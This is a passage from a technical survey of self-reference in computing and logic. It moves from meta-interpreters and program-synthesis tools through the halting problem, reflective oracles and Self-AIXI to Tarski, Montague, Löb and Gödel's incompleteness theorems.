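The interpreter is finished when no goals are left. Otherwise it takes the first goal, finds a rule whose conclusion matches, proves that rule's conditions, and goes on to the other goals. This behaves exactly like ordinary Prolog, but it exposes the current and remaining goals as data, so a programmer can extend the interpreter.

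Amin, Byrd and Rompf, in *Prolog-Style Meta-Programming miniKanren*, brought the method to miniKanren, a logic language embedded in Scheme. Their second interpreter records the goals it has tried. Their third adds one line, which makes a goal fail if it is already in the record. Given the circuit, the third interpreter searches for paths from a, then b, then c. When it reaches the goal of finding paths from a again, that goal is already in the record, so it fails. The interpreter returns b, c, a and stops.

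This rule does roughly what Doyle wanted from a solver that could detect loops, but it is slightly wrong. The record includes goals the interpreter has already proved as well as those it is still working on, so a rule that needs the same fact twice fails even if the fact is true. A program can therefore keep an accurate record of its activity and still respond to it badly.

Amin and colleagues also built an interpreter that explains failures, whereas an ordinary logic program that fails returns no answers. The interpreter checks the types in a small functional language. When it receives a function that applies its input to itself, it returns the attempted proof with the faulty step marked. The proof fails because the input would have to be both a function from some type T₁ to another type and a member of T₁.

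The extra layer slows programs down. In one case, Amin and colleagues removed the interpretation overhead by specialising a general interpreter for simple automata to a particular automaton. The user had to choose which steps the system would carry out in advance, a choice Doyle had hoped to leave to the solver. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, without timings.

Two 1982 articles popularized meta-interpreters in Prolog, but Hill and Lloyd later called these programs fatally flawed. They objected that many meta-interpreters rely on Prolog features with no clear logical meaning, and that it is hard to say what the variables in untyped rules range over. Martens and de Schreye replied that the second problem affects all untyped logic programming and that a reasonable account of these programs is possible.

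In these examples the meta-interpreter keeps the record of goals, and the programmer decides how to use it. The `path` program can't read the record or add its own advice, so the record is an incomplete self-model, although it gives the programmer a good deal of control.

### Later prototypes

Doyle had rejected constant self-inspection as too slow, but Valitutti and Trautteur (2017) made it the basis of their design in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*. They objected that reflection in existing languages occurs only at isolated moments, when a program invokes it. They wanted a program to have information about itself at every step. They took this idea from theories in which a mental state is conscious if a second, simultaneous state is about it.

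They reached this by adding to the interpreter's basic loop in stages. Suppose the interpreter is running the three-line countdown program and has come to `n = n - 1`.

1. In the ordinary loop, it carries out the instruction.
2. If it also returns the text of the instruction each time, the result is a trace, like a debugger's.
3. If it then carries out that text as well, there are two identical runs, which proceed in step.
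4. If it inserts an extra instruction into the second run, that run becomes an augmented version of the first.
5. If the extra instruction fetches the text of the whole program, or some part of it, the second run has access at every step to the code of the first.

Valitutti and Trautteur call the last stage reflexion. To show that it was feasible, they added only a few function calls to a Lisp evaluator written in Lisp.

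The second run could help with problem solving by letting the system try out a change there before making it in the first. The prototype does not do this yet. Valitutti and Trautteur left open how far the second run should affect the first, so the causal connection that Smith required works in only one direction. They reported no timings, but named efficiency as a crucial issue because each instruction runs at least twice. The two runs must also keep separate values of n, or every pass would subtract 2, and an instruction that moves a robot's arm can't simply be repeated. They suggested letting a robot run the original while an online service runs the augmented copy.

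In the talk *Self-conscious Reflexive Interpreters*, on joint work with Nada Amin, Byrd returned to Doyle's proposal and connected it with the work of McCarthy, Minsky and Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO generated its own rules of thumb. By 2023 Byrd and Amin had begun to build BAT, an advice taker for writing short programs.

BAT calls a tool named Barliman to write the programs. Barliman is based on a relational interpreter, which Byrd had described in an earlier talk, *Relational Interpreters, Program Synthesis, and Barliman*. An ordinary interpreter takes a program and produces its result. A relational interpreter defines which programs go with which results, so one can also give it a result and ask for a program that produces it. If one asks for a program whose result is its own text, it produces a quine.

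Barliman is powerful but has no self-model, and it can't detect when it is stuck. In a demonstration, Byrd asked it for a function that joins two lists. Given only the example of two empty lists, it produced a function that always returns an empty list, which fits the example but doesn't join lists in general. Given two more examples, including one that joined (a b c) to (d e), it searched without finding an answer. Byrd then specified that the function takes two inputs and outlined a loop over the first list, and Barliman filled in the rest.

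A beginner could have guessed those hints from the examples, and BAT is meant to do the same and pass them on to Barliman. At the time of the talk, BAT could work out from the examples how many inputs a function takes, which cuts down Barliman's search considerably. It also had explicit concepts for itself, its user, its history and the resources available to it. The conversation in which it would report that it was stuck and ask for advice was only a sketch. Byrd and Amin had not released the program, and Byrd warned that their approach might be entirely wrong.

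In *Multi-stage Relational Programming*, a later paper from the same group, Ballantyne, Sanna and colleagues (2025) changed the solver rather than the adviser. They extended miniKanren so that a relational interpreter can do part of its work in advance. They compared the new version with the old on several tasks that involve finding a program, and found significant gains in speed. The speedup comes from removing steps of interpretation, as in Doyle's plan compilation, but here a programmer marks the steps and the system needs no record of its own goals.

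## What a program cannot compute about itself

Doyle wanted his solver to detect when it was repeating itself, and one miniKanren interpreter can detect a simple kind of loop. But no program can detect every endless run. Turing proved this in 1936 by imagining a machine that tests other machines in turn until it has to test itself.

### Turing's proof

Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints 0s and 1s forever, like the two-instruction machine that alternates between them, and circular if it prints only finitely many. Suppose a machine D could read any number and correctly report whether it describes a circle-free machine. Turing combined D with the universal machine U to make a machine H, which goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each number N, H does the following.

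1. D tests N. If N does not describe a circle-free machine, H moves on to the next number.
2. If N does, H adds 1 to its count of the circle-free machines found so far. Call the new count R.
3. H uses U to run machine N until that machine has printed R figures, and then prints the last of those figures itself.

H therefore prints the first figure of the first circle-free machine, the second figure of the second, and so on. When H reaches the number of the alternating machine, it prints 0 if R is odd and 1 if R is even.

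It seems that H can never get stuck. D always produces an answer, and a circle-free machine always prints another figure if U runs it for long enough. There are infinitely many circle-free machines, so H prints forever and is circle-free too.

But H has its own description number, K. Suppose H has printed 999 figures when it reaches K. If D classifies H as circle-free, H has to run a copy of itself until the copy has printed 1,000 figures. The copy prints the same 999, reaches K, and has to run another copy to find the thousandth. That copy does the same, so none of them ever prints it. H stops at 999 figures and is therefore circular. If D classifies H as circular, H skips K and goes on printing for ever, so it is circle-free. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

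Turing knew a shorter proof, in which the machine swaps 0 and 1 in every figure it copies. When it reaches its own number, K, it would have to print a figure that differs from itself. He thought this proof was sound but might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". In the longer proof, H copies each figure unchanged, and it fails at K because the figure it has to copy is the one it is about to print.

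He then showed that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine M ever prints a 0. Suppose one could. Another machine, G, could then use it to test M, then M with its first 0 changed to another symbol, then M with its first two 0s changed, and so on. G would print a 0 whenever a test found no 0 left. Testing whether G ever prints a 0 would therefore show whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same procedure works for 1s, and the two results together would show whether M is circle-free.

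### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Modern textbooks usually ask whether a program stops, not whether it prints for ever. The halting problem is to decide, from the text of any program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a function `halts` always did this correctly. Then consider this program, where the first line stands for the method, guaranteed by Kleene's recursion theorem, of obtaining one's own text:

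```
t = (the full text of this program)
if halts(t):
    while True: pass
```

If `halts` returns True, the last line loops forever. If it returns False, the program skips the loop and stops. Both answers are wrong, so a correct `halts` function cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof again uses a program with its own text. Suppose `decide` could do it, and let `a` be a program with the property and `b` a program without it. A third program applies `decide` to its own text, then behaves like `b` if the answer is yes and like `a` if the answer is no. This program has the property exactly when `decide` answers no, so `decide` is wrong about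 it.

Case's examples of higher-level self-knowledge include a property of this kind, namely that the function a machine computes always increases. The length of a program's text is not such a property, and neither is whether the program halts within a thousand steps, which anyone can check by running it that long.

Both theorems rule out a method that always gives an answer and is right about every program, but they do not make any particular program unpredictable. For each program, either a very short program that prints "halts" or one that prints "never halts" gives the right answer, though it may be hard to find out which. Sometimes it is easy, as with the countdown program, which a short proof showed to halt from every positive start.

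A checker can also avoid errors if it is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, it could run each program for a million steps, print "halts" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise print "don't know". This checker always halts, so a programmer could add a line that makes it correctly print "halts" when its input is its own text.

Turing noted that one can often prove that whole classes of machines are circle-free. As far as he knew, it might be possible to work out whether each of the first thousand numbers, or the first million, describes a circle-free machine. But no uniform process would settle every number, so people would eventually need an essentially new method to get further.

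### The contrary program

Predicting an output runs into the same difficulty as predicting a halt. Let `predict` be a function that takes the text of a program and returns the number the program will print. The contrary program calls it and does the opposite:

```
t = (the full text of this program)
if predict(t) == 1: print(0)
else: print(1)
```

`predict` is wrong about the contrary program whatever it returns. Suppose it works by running a program for 1,000 steps and returning 0 if the program has printed nothing by then. Given t, it starts a copy of the contrary program, which calls `predict`, which starts another copy. The 1,000 steps run out before any copy prints anything, so `predict` returns 0 and the contrary program prints 1.

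Someone outside the program can predict this easily. If each simulated step takes 20 real ones, the whole run takes a little over 20,000 steps, and an observer who runs a copy for 30,000 steps sees it print 1. Her extra time helps, but she succeeds because the program never receives her answer. If a programmer raised the limit inside `predict` to 30,000, the result would be a new contrary program that also printed 1, after about 600,000 steps, and `predict` would still return 0. With no limit, the copies would start further copies forever, as in Turing's proof, and the program would never print anything.

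An operator can therefore predict even this program, as long as the program cannot access her prediction before it acts. External control differs from internal control in this respect, because a system has access to any prediction it makes about itself.

Two programs that try to predict each other can face the same limits as a program that tries to predict itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's text. They cannot both predict correctly, because the first would then choose the same as the second, while the second would choose the opposite of the first. If each tries to predict by running the other, neither ever chooses.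 The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who said that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it must "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

### Languages in which every program halts

One way to avoid endless runs is to use what logicians call a total language, which doesn't allow them. For example, a language could offer only arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Programs in a total language don't need a halting test, but the restriction limits how they can describe themselves.

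Suppose a total language contains its own interpreter, u. Given the code number of any program p and an input x, u(p, x) returns what p returns on x. Then the language also contains the program

q(x) = u(x, x) + 1.

This program has a code number too. Running q on its own code gives

q(q) = u(q, q) + 1 = q(q) + 1.

In an ordinary language, the equation would only show that q runs forever on that input. But q must return a number in a total language, and no number equals itself plus 1, so the interpreter cannot exist. Ding and Zhang (2024) point out in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that the same proof works for any class of always-halting programs that can express a step such as adding 1.

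*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a total language with a rich type system. Many researchers had concluded that no total language could have a self-interpreter of any kind. A type describes what kind of thing an expression is, such as a number or a function from numbers to numbers, and a type checker rejects programs that apply an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

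In their system, a program's representation carries the program's type. This blocks the expression u(x, x), which uses x as both a function's code and that function's input. In the simplest case, if x represents a function that takes inputs of type A, then A would have to be the type of x, and so would have to contain itself. The type checker can therefore reject q before the contradiction arises.

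Their definition requires a self-interpreter to turn the representation of any valid program back into that program. It also requires every representation to be fully evaluated, with no computation left to do, which prevents a program from serving as its own representation. Different programs must have different representations, even if they compute the same thing.

Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, noticed that these conditions allow a self-interpreter for practically any total language that can express numbers and pairs. He gave one for System T, a much weaker language than F-omega, and admitted that he had abused the definition to do it. For instance, one can represent a program by a pair containing its fully evaluated form and a number that encodes its text. The number gives different programs different representations, and the "interpreter"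 only has to return the evaluated form. András Kovács objected in a comment that nothing inside the language shows whether such a pair came from a program or is arbitrary data.

Bauer argued that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a good structure that his own lacks, but that their definition does not capture this structure, and he asked for a better definition. He also confirmed the old result when codes are ordinary numbers. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of description.

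Ding and Zhang then restored the barrier for F-omega itself. They pointed out that real interpreters receive programs as plain text and check the types themselves. Their interpreter would take the number of any text and return either the number of the fully evaluated result or an error value. Since every code then has the same type, the type checker no longer blocks the diagonal construction, and the contradiction returns. The proof also assumes a function that joins the code of a program to the code of its input, roughly by pasting two texts together. They left open whether a cleaner definition could avoid this assumption.

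The result about plain text seems more relevant to self-models, because a program that reads its own source file receives a string. Such a program can still interpret its language partially. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown wrote a System T program that evaluates System T expressions using "fuel", a limit on how much work it may do. It can finish evaluating any given expression if it has enough fuel. But no System T program can compute how much fuel is enough for every expression, because combining that program with Brown's would produce the interpreter that the theorem rules out.

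### Storing one's own state

A machine can hold its whole program, but it cannot in general hold an exact copy of its whole current state in one part of its memory, because the part has fewer possible states than the whole. A memory of 3 bits can be in 2³ = 8 states, but any 2 of those bits can be in only 4. If those 2 bits are used to record the state of all 3, at least two different states must share a record, so the record does not always determine which state the memory is in. The same holds for any memory of n bits and any smaller part of m bits, since 2ᵐ is less than 2ⁿ.

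The argument assumes that the machine can be in any of the 2ⁿ states. If the third bit of a 3-bit machine is always a copy of the first, 2 bits are enough to record its state. So a part of the memory can record the whole only if the rest adds no information. The program text does not cause this problem because it stays the same while the machine runs.

A machine with free memory can also copy everything in use to an empty area. The copy exactly records the machine's state just before copying began, but not its current state, which now includes the copy. 3-Lisp avoids the problem differently, by giving a reflective procedure only the state of the level below its own.

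Limited memory also makes the halting problem decidable. Within 2ⁿ steps, a machine with n bits of memory and no input must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. An observer with a counter can therefore decide whether the machine halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps. The counter needs as much memory as the machine, so the observer must be larger than the machine it studies. The run can also be impractically long. For a memory of only 300 bits, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

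### Predictions that use chance

Computability theorists often study oracles, imaginary devices that a program can call to get answers it could not compute. A halting oracle would settle the halting problem for all ordinary programs, but not for programs that can call the same oracle, because such a program could look up whether it will halt and then do the opposite.

Fallenstein and colleagues found a kind of oracle that can answer questions about programs that use it. They called it a reflective oracle, and it avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random. A call O(M, p) asks whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is greater than p. For a program M that always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

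- if the probability is above p, the oracle returns 1;
- if it is below p, the oracle returns 0;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may return either, with any probability.

The contrary program now calls the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

Let a be the probability that this call returns 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 0.5, the oracle would have to return 1 every time, making a equal to 1 and 1 − a equal to 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a were below 0.5, the oracle would have to return 0 every time, making a equal to 0 and 1 − a equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. So 1 − a must be 0.5. The oracle and M then each return 0 and 1 equally often, and all three rules hold.

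The solution gives M a correct description of its own tendencies but no way to predict its next output. Oracle calls are independent, so an observer who also calls O(M, 0.5) gets an answer that matches M's output only half the time. But O(M, 0.4) always returns 1 and O(M, 0.6) always returns 0, and by narrowing the gap between the thresholds she can find the probability as precisely as she likes.

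Such an oracle exists only if one set of answer probabilities works for all programs at once. Those probabilities determine how the programs behave, and the programs' behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that at least one set of probabilities is consistent with the behaviour it produces but gives no method for finding one.

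They then applied the oracle to games. If each player uses one call to the oracle to choose the action with the higher expected payoff, the players always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. The theory doesn't need to give players a special status, because each treats the other as one more program in its environment.

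*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that also covers programs that may never halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle treats the probability of 1 as some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7 and assigns the remainder to 0. Its answers therefore don't reveal whether the program halts.

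No reflective oracle is computable in the ordinary sense, but some are limit-computable: an ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the right value, without ever showing how close they are. The halting problem is also limit-computable. You can start with the guess that a program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but while the program is still running, nobody can be sure that the guess won't change.

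Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for programs that output 0 or 1. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to any finite set of outputs. Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because an oracle may assign any output probabilities to a program that never halts, and these choices can encode information that no computable sequence of approximations converges to.

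The 2025 paper mainly concerns a problem from game theory. A player who learns about opponents from experience has to start with a set of strategies the opponents might be using. Ideally this set is wide and includes the best responses of players who reason in the same way, but those responses depend on everyone's beliefs about everyone else. Game theorists had found only small sets that worked. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct one that contains every computable strategy. They also showed that some limit-computable strategies converge on nearly best responses even when the players do not know which game they are playing.

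Wyeth and colleagues applied the same construction to an agent that predicts itself. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, plans by working through its possible future actions. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, which predicts its future actions from a model of its own behaviour and chooses the best current action given that prediction. Catt and colleagues assumed that the self-model's set of possible strategies includes the agent's actual strategy, but they did not construct a set for which this is true. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set. This fills one gap in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI, although Wyeth and colleagues left another technical condition unproved.

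All these results assume that every agent uses the same reflective oracle, and different oracles can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players. They consider it sensible for self-prediction, because a single agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. They also expect the convergence results to hold even if the environment doesn't use an oracle.

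## What a reasoner cannot say or prove about itself

The contrary program defeats its predictor because it can obtain its own text. Similarly, a sentence of arithmetic can refer to its own number, so a theory that can express statements about its own sentences contains some that are about themselves. These sentences limit what the theory can define and prove.

### The diagonal lemma

Write ⌜A⌝ for the number that encodes the sentence A, and let F(x) be any formula about a number x. The diagonal lemma states that there is a sentence D for which any theory with enough arithmetic proves

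D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

The sign ↔ means "if and only if", so D holds exactly when D's own number has the property F. If F(x) means that x encodes a sentence with fewer than a million symbols, D amounts to "this sentence has fewer than a million symbols".

To find D, let d be the function that takes the number of a formula with a gap x, writes that number into the gap, and returns the number of the resulting sentence. Like the function S in Kleene's proof, d edits text, and arithmetic can describe this edit. Let n be the number of the formula F(d(x)), and let D be F(d(n)). Then d(n) is the number of the sentence we get by writing n into the gap in F(d(x)). That sentence is F(d(n)), which is D, so d(n) equals ⌜D⌝ and D is equivalent to F(⌜D⌝).

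D contains a recipe for computing its own number, much as a quine contains a recipe for printing its own text.

### Truth

The liar paradox concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Alfred Tarski turned the paradox into a theorem in the 1930s. He held that an adequate definition of truth must yield, for every sentence A,

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

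Suppose a theory with enough arithmetic had a formula True(x) for which it proved all these equivalences. The diagonal lemma, applied to "x is not true", gives a sentence L with

L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝),

where ¬ means "not". Tarski's condition for L itself is True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together they give True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction. So no consistent theory of this kind can define its own truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), Gödel seems to have proved this before Tarski did.

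Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages. The lowest has no word for truth, and each language above it has a truth predicate only for sentences of the languages below. No language can express the untruth of its own sentences, so nobody can form the liar sentence.

The hierarchy also forbids harmless sentences. In an example from Saul Kripke, Jones says that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that all of Jones's statements about Watergate are true. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other. But the facts usually determine whether each statement is true. Suppose Nixon made three other statements about Watergate, all false, and Jones made no others. Then at least three of Nixon's four statements are false, so Jones's statement is true, and so is Nixon's statement about Jones.

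Kripke's 1975 theory follows the order of that reasoning. At the start, the truth predicate applies to nothing, and every sentence that contains it may be undefined. The theory then labels as true or false the sentences that ordinary facts settle. These labels settle further sentences, and the process repeats until it adds nothing new. Jones's statement gets its value once Nixon's three false statements have theirs, and Nixon's remark gets its value from Jones's. If Nixon had instead made only two other statements, one true and one false, Jones would be right exactly if Nixon's remark about him were false, so neither would ever get a value. The liar sentence never gets one either.

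At the end of Kripke's construction, each sentence A has the same status as True(⌜A⌝), so the language contains a partial truth predicate for itself. But the language cannot fully describe the outcome. The liar sentence is not true, but the sentence that would state this is the liar sentence itself, which is undefined. A reasoner that used Kripke's predicate would need a second, richer language to list the sentences that the predicate leaves undefined.

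### Truth replaced by probability

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out another reply at a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

Let P(A) be the probability that a system gives to the sentence A, and let "prob" be the system's own symbol for P. Ideally, if P(A) were 0.7, the system would be certain that prob(⌜A⌝) = 0.7. The diagonal lemma rules this out, because it provides a sentence H with

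H ↔ prob(⌜H⌝) < 0.5.

If P(H) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that and therefore certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were 0.5 or more, the system would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore weakened the requirement slightly. Whenever P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system must be certain that prob(⌜A⌝) lies strictly between a and b. Values of P(H) above or below 0.5 still lead to contradictions, but 0.5 no longer does. The system is certain that prob(⌜H⌝) is within any positive margin of 0.5, but it gives a probability of only 0.5 to the claim that prob(⌜H⌝) is below 0.5. The contrary program with a reflective oracle also reached 0.5, for much the same reason.

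They proved that some assignment of probabilities meets this condition for all sentences at once. A reasoner with such an assignment could state its confidence in any of its beliefs, in its own language, to any desired precision. But the proof, like the one for reflective oracles, relies on a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute the assignment. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* applies Kripke's construction to the same problem, but for some sentences this determines only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1.

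### Knowledge and belief

A reasoner might manage without a definition of truth if it could describe what it knows. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* explains that researchers in artificial intelligence wanted knowledge to be a predicate of sentences, like True(x), so that an agent could make general statements about beliefs, such as "I know everything that agent 2 knows". Perlis's *Languages with Self Reference II* argues that an intelligent reasoner also needs to be able to state that one of its own beliefs may be false. This statement quantifies over all the reasoner's beliefs and may itself be one of them.

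Richard Montague showed in 1963 that four natural axioms for such a predicate contradict one another:

1. Know(⌜A⌝) → A. Whatever the reasoner knows is true.
2. Know(⌜Know(⌜A⌝) → A⌝). The reasoner knows each case of the first axiom.
3. Know(⌜A⌝) for every theorem A of arithmetic.
4. Know(⌜A → B⌝) → (Know(⌜A⌝) → Know(⌜B⌝)). The reasoner knows what follows from its knowledge.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence U with U ↔ ¬Know(⌜U⌝), which amounts to "the reasoner does not know this sentence". The contradiction then follows in four steps.

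1. Suppose the reasoner knows U. By the first axiom, U is true, so the reasoner does not know U. Hence the supposition is false, and the reasoner does not know U.
2. U is equivalent to exactly that, so U is true.
3. The argument so far used only logic, the equivalence for U, and one case of the first axiom. The reasoner knows all of these by axioms 2 and 3, and by axiom 4 it knows their consequences. So it knows U.
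4. This contradicts the first step.

Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 that a similar set of axioms for belief is inconsistent even without the claim that the reasoner is always right. Under these axioms, the reasoner believes that each of its beliefs is true, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and never believes a contradiction. Let U now be equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe U". By the argument above, carried out within its beliefs, the reasoner comes to believe that it does not believe U, and so comes to believe U. But then it also believes that it believes U, which gives it contradictory beliefs.

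A single contradiction is dangerous for an AI system that stores beliefs about its own beliefs, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The system could derive both that a plan is safe and that it is unsafe. Doyle was designing the kind of system that could have this problem, because he wanted SEAN's knowledge of itself and of everything else to be in a single language. A program that searches for useful conclusions might never come across U, but a user could start the derivation by typing U in. The full derivation takes about fifteen lines.

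Montague concluded that "it is necessary that" should be an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does, instead of a predicate, which applies to a sentence's name. Standard logics of knowledge take the same approach. They have no diagonal lemma, so they cannot construct U, but an operator cannot apply to a variable, so they also cannot express "one of my beliefs is false". Perlis argued that operators are no safer than predicates once a logic has enough self-reference to express such sentences. Grim (1993) called the conventional case for preferring operators seriously incomplete, citing several results showing that predicates can be used consistently.

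One of those results came in 1986 from Jim des Rivières, who had earlier helped implement 3-Lisp, and Hector Levesque. They kept the predicate but restricted the axioms to what they called regular sentences, in which Know always applies to a quoted regular formula, never directly to a variable. "The agent knows Mike's telephone number" and "agent 1 believes that agent 2 is right about when the train leaves" are regular. With this restriction, both Montague's axioms and Thomason's are consistent.

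The restriction works because a quoted formula has fewer layers of Know than the sentence around it. Whether the reasoner should count as knowing A depends on A, which may depend on a shorter quotation, and so on, but the chain always ends. U does not fit this pattern because it computes its own number, so it is not regular and the axioms do not apply to it.

Some useful sentences are not regular either. Bolander's example is a user's belief that a system utters only what it believes. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result in 1998 to sentences that generalise over regular sentences, so the user can believe this about the system's regular utterances. A reasoner can likewise express that one of its regular beliefs is false. Bolander then derived both results from the theory of logic programs. He treated each sentence as a goal that depends on simpler goals and showed that every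 chain of dependencies ends. He also allowed Know to apply to unrestricted variables where it is not under a negation. A reasoner can therefore have a good deal of general self-knowledge, though its axioms must exclude the sentences that produce paradoxes.

### Löb's theorem

A formal theory needs no new axioms to describe its own proofs, because it can define Prov. Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), the arithmetical sentence which holds when the theory proves A. Rautenberg (2010), in *On the Theory of Self-Reference*, begins with three derivability conditions:

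1. If the theory proves A, it proves □A.
2. The theory proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. The theory proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because checking a given proof is a finite calculation, which can be repeated in arithmetic. The second holds because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and one more step, is a proof of B. The third is the first condition stated as a theorem of the theory.

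So □ satisfies Montague's third and fourth axioms. His first axiom would be □A → A. People who trust the theory accept this sentence for every A, because they think whatever the theory proves is true. But if the theory proved it for every A, then by the first derivability condition it would also prove Montague's second axiom, □(□A → A), and by his theorem it would be inconsistent. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory can prove □P → P for a particular sentence P only if it also proves P.

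The idea comes from a paradox named after Haskell Curry. Consider "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, so he exists. This shows that *if* the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is exactly the sentence, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Assume that the theory proves □P → P, and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence C with C ↔ (□C → P). The theory then proves each of these lines:

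1. C → (□C → P), from the choice of C.
2. □(C → (□C → P)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □C → □(□C → P), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □C → (□□C → □P), from line 3 by the second condition again.
5. □C → □□C, by the third condition.
6. □C → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □C → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. C, from line 7 and the choice of C.
9. □C, from line 8 by the first condition.
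10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. If "provable" were replaced with "true", the assumption would hold for every P, including false ones, and the proof would again establish that Santa Claus exists.

Surprisingly, a sentence P equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is itself provable, and hence true. This follows from Löb's theorem, because □P → P (if P is provable, then P) holds by definition. No similar argument settles "this sentence is true", which Kripke's construction leaves undefined.

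Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own soundness. In Weyhrauch's FOL, once the metatheory proved that A was provable, A could be asserted in the theory. This rule connected two theories, and the theory itself did not have to prove □A → A ("if A is provable, then A"). A program may need that implication to rely on proofs produced by a rewritten version of itself.

### Gödel's two theorems

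Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, with G ↔ ¬□G. If the theory proved G, it would also prove □G by the first derivability condition and ¬□G by the choice of G, so it would be inconsistent. If a consistent theory proved ¬G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which is false. Consistency alone does not rule this out, because some consistent theories prove false statements of this kind. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency is enough to rule out both a proof and a refutation. This establishes the first incompleteness theorem: any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted.

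Whether a theory must be incomplete depends partly on how much arithmetic it contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is the usual theory of real numbers with both operations. But a theory that contains enough arithmetic stays incomplete whatever axioms one adds, as long as it remains consistent and a machine can still recognise the axioms.

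Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence 0 = 1. Because P is false, □P → P is equivalent to ¬□P, which means that the theory does not prove 0 = 1. This is a standard way to express the theory's consistency. Call this sentence Con. If the theory proved Con, it would prove □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

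McCarthy pointed out in a short note, *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981), that if a program knows everything that follows from its knowledge, then a proof that it does not know some fact is also a proof that it is consistent, since an inconsistent program would know everything. In terms of provability, a consistent theory cannot prove ¬□A, the statement that it does not prove A, for any sentence A, not even 0 = 1. A program can still report that a million-step search found no proof of A, because that is a finite calculation, but it cannot prove from its own axioms alone that no proof exists.

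### Can a system derive its own limits?

People often conclude from these theorems that a formal system cannot know its own limits. In the draft paper *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) makes this claim about all "finite syntactic systems", which he says include firewalls, program verifiers and language models. He argues that such a system cannot come up with the idea that it has limits, though it can understand the idea if someone supplies it. On this view, an AI system that mentions its limitations must have got the idea from outside.

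Arithmetic is a counterexample. It proves

Con → ¬□Con,

which states that if arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. As Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, explains, the usual proof of the second theorem works by carrying out the argument about G inside the theory. With the derivability conditions this is short:

1. □G → □□G, by the third condition.
2. □G → □¬□G, because the theory proves G → ¬□G.
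3. □G → □(0 = 1), because □G and ¬□G contradict each other.
4. Con → ¬□G, which is line 3 turned round.
5. Con → G, from line 4 and the choice of G.
6. G → Con, because an inconsistent theory would prove everything, including G.
7. Con → ¬□Con, because lines 5 and 6 make G and Con provably equivalent, so that Con can replace G in line 4.

A program can find a proof of the theorem without outside help. If it lists the proofs of arithmetic in order of length, it will eventually print one. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that one can find G mechanically from a specification of the theory, and by Kleene's theorem a program can obtain its own specification.

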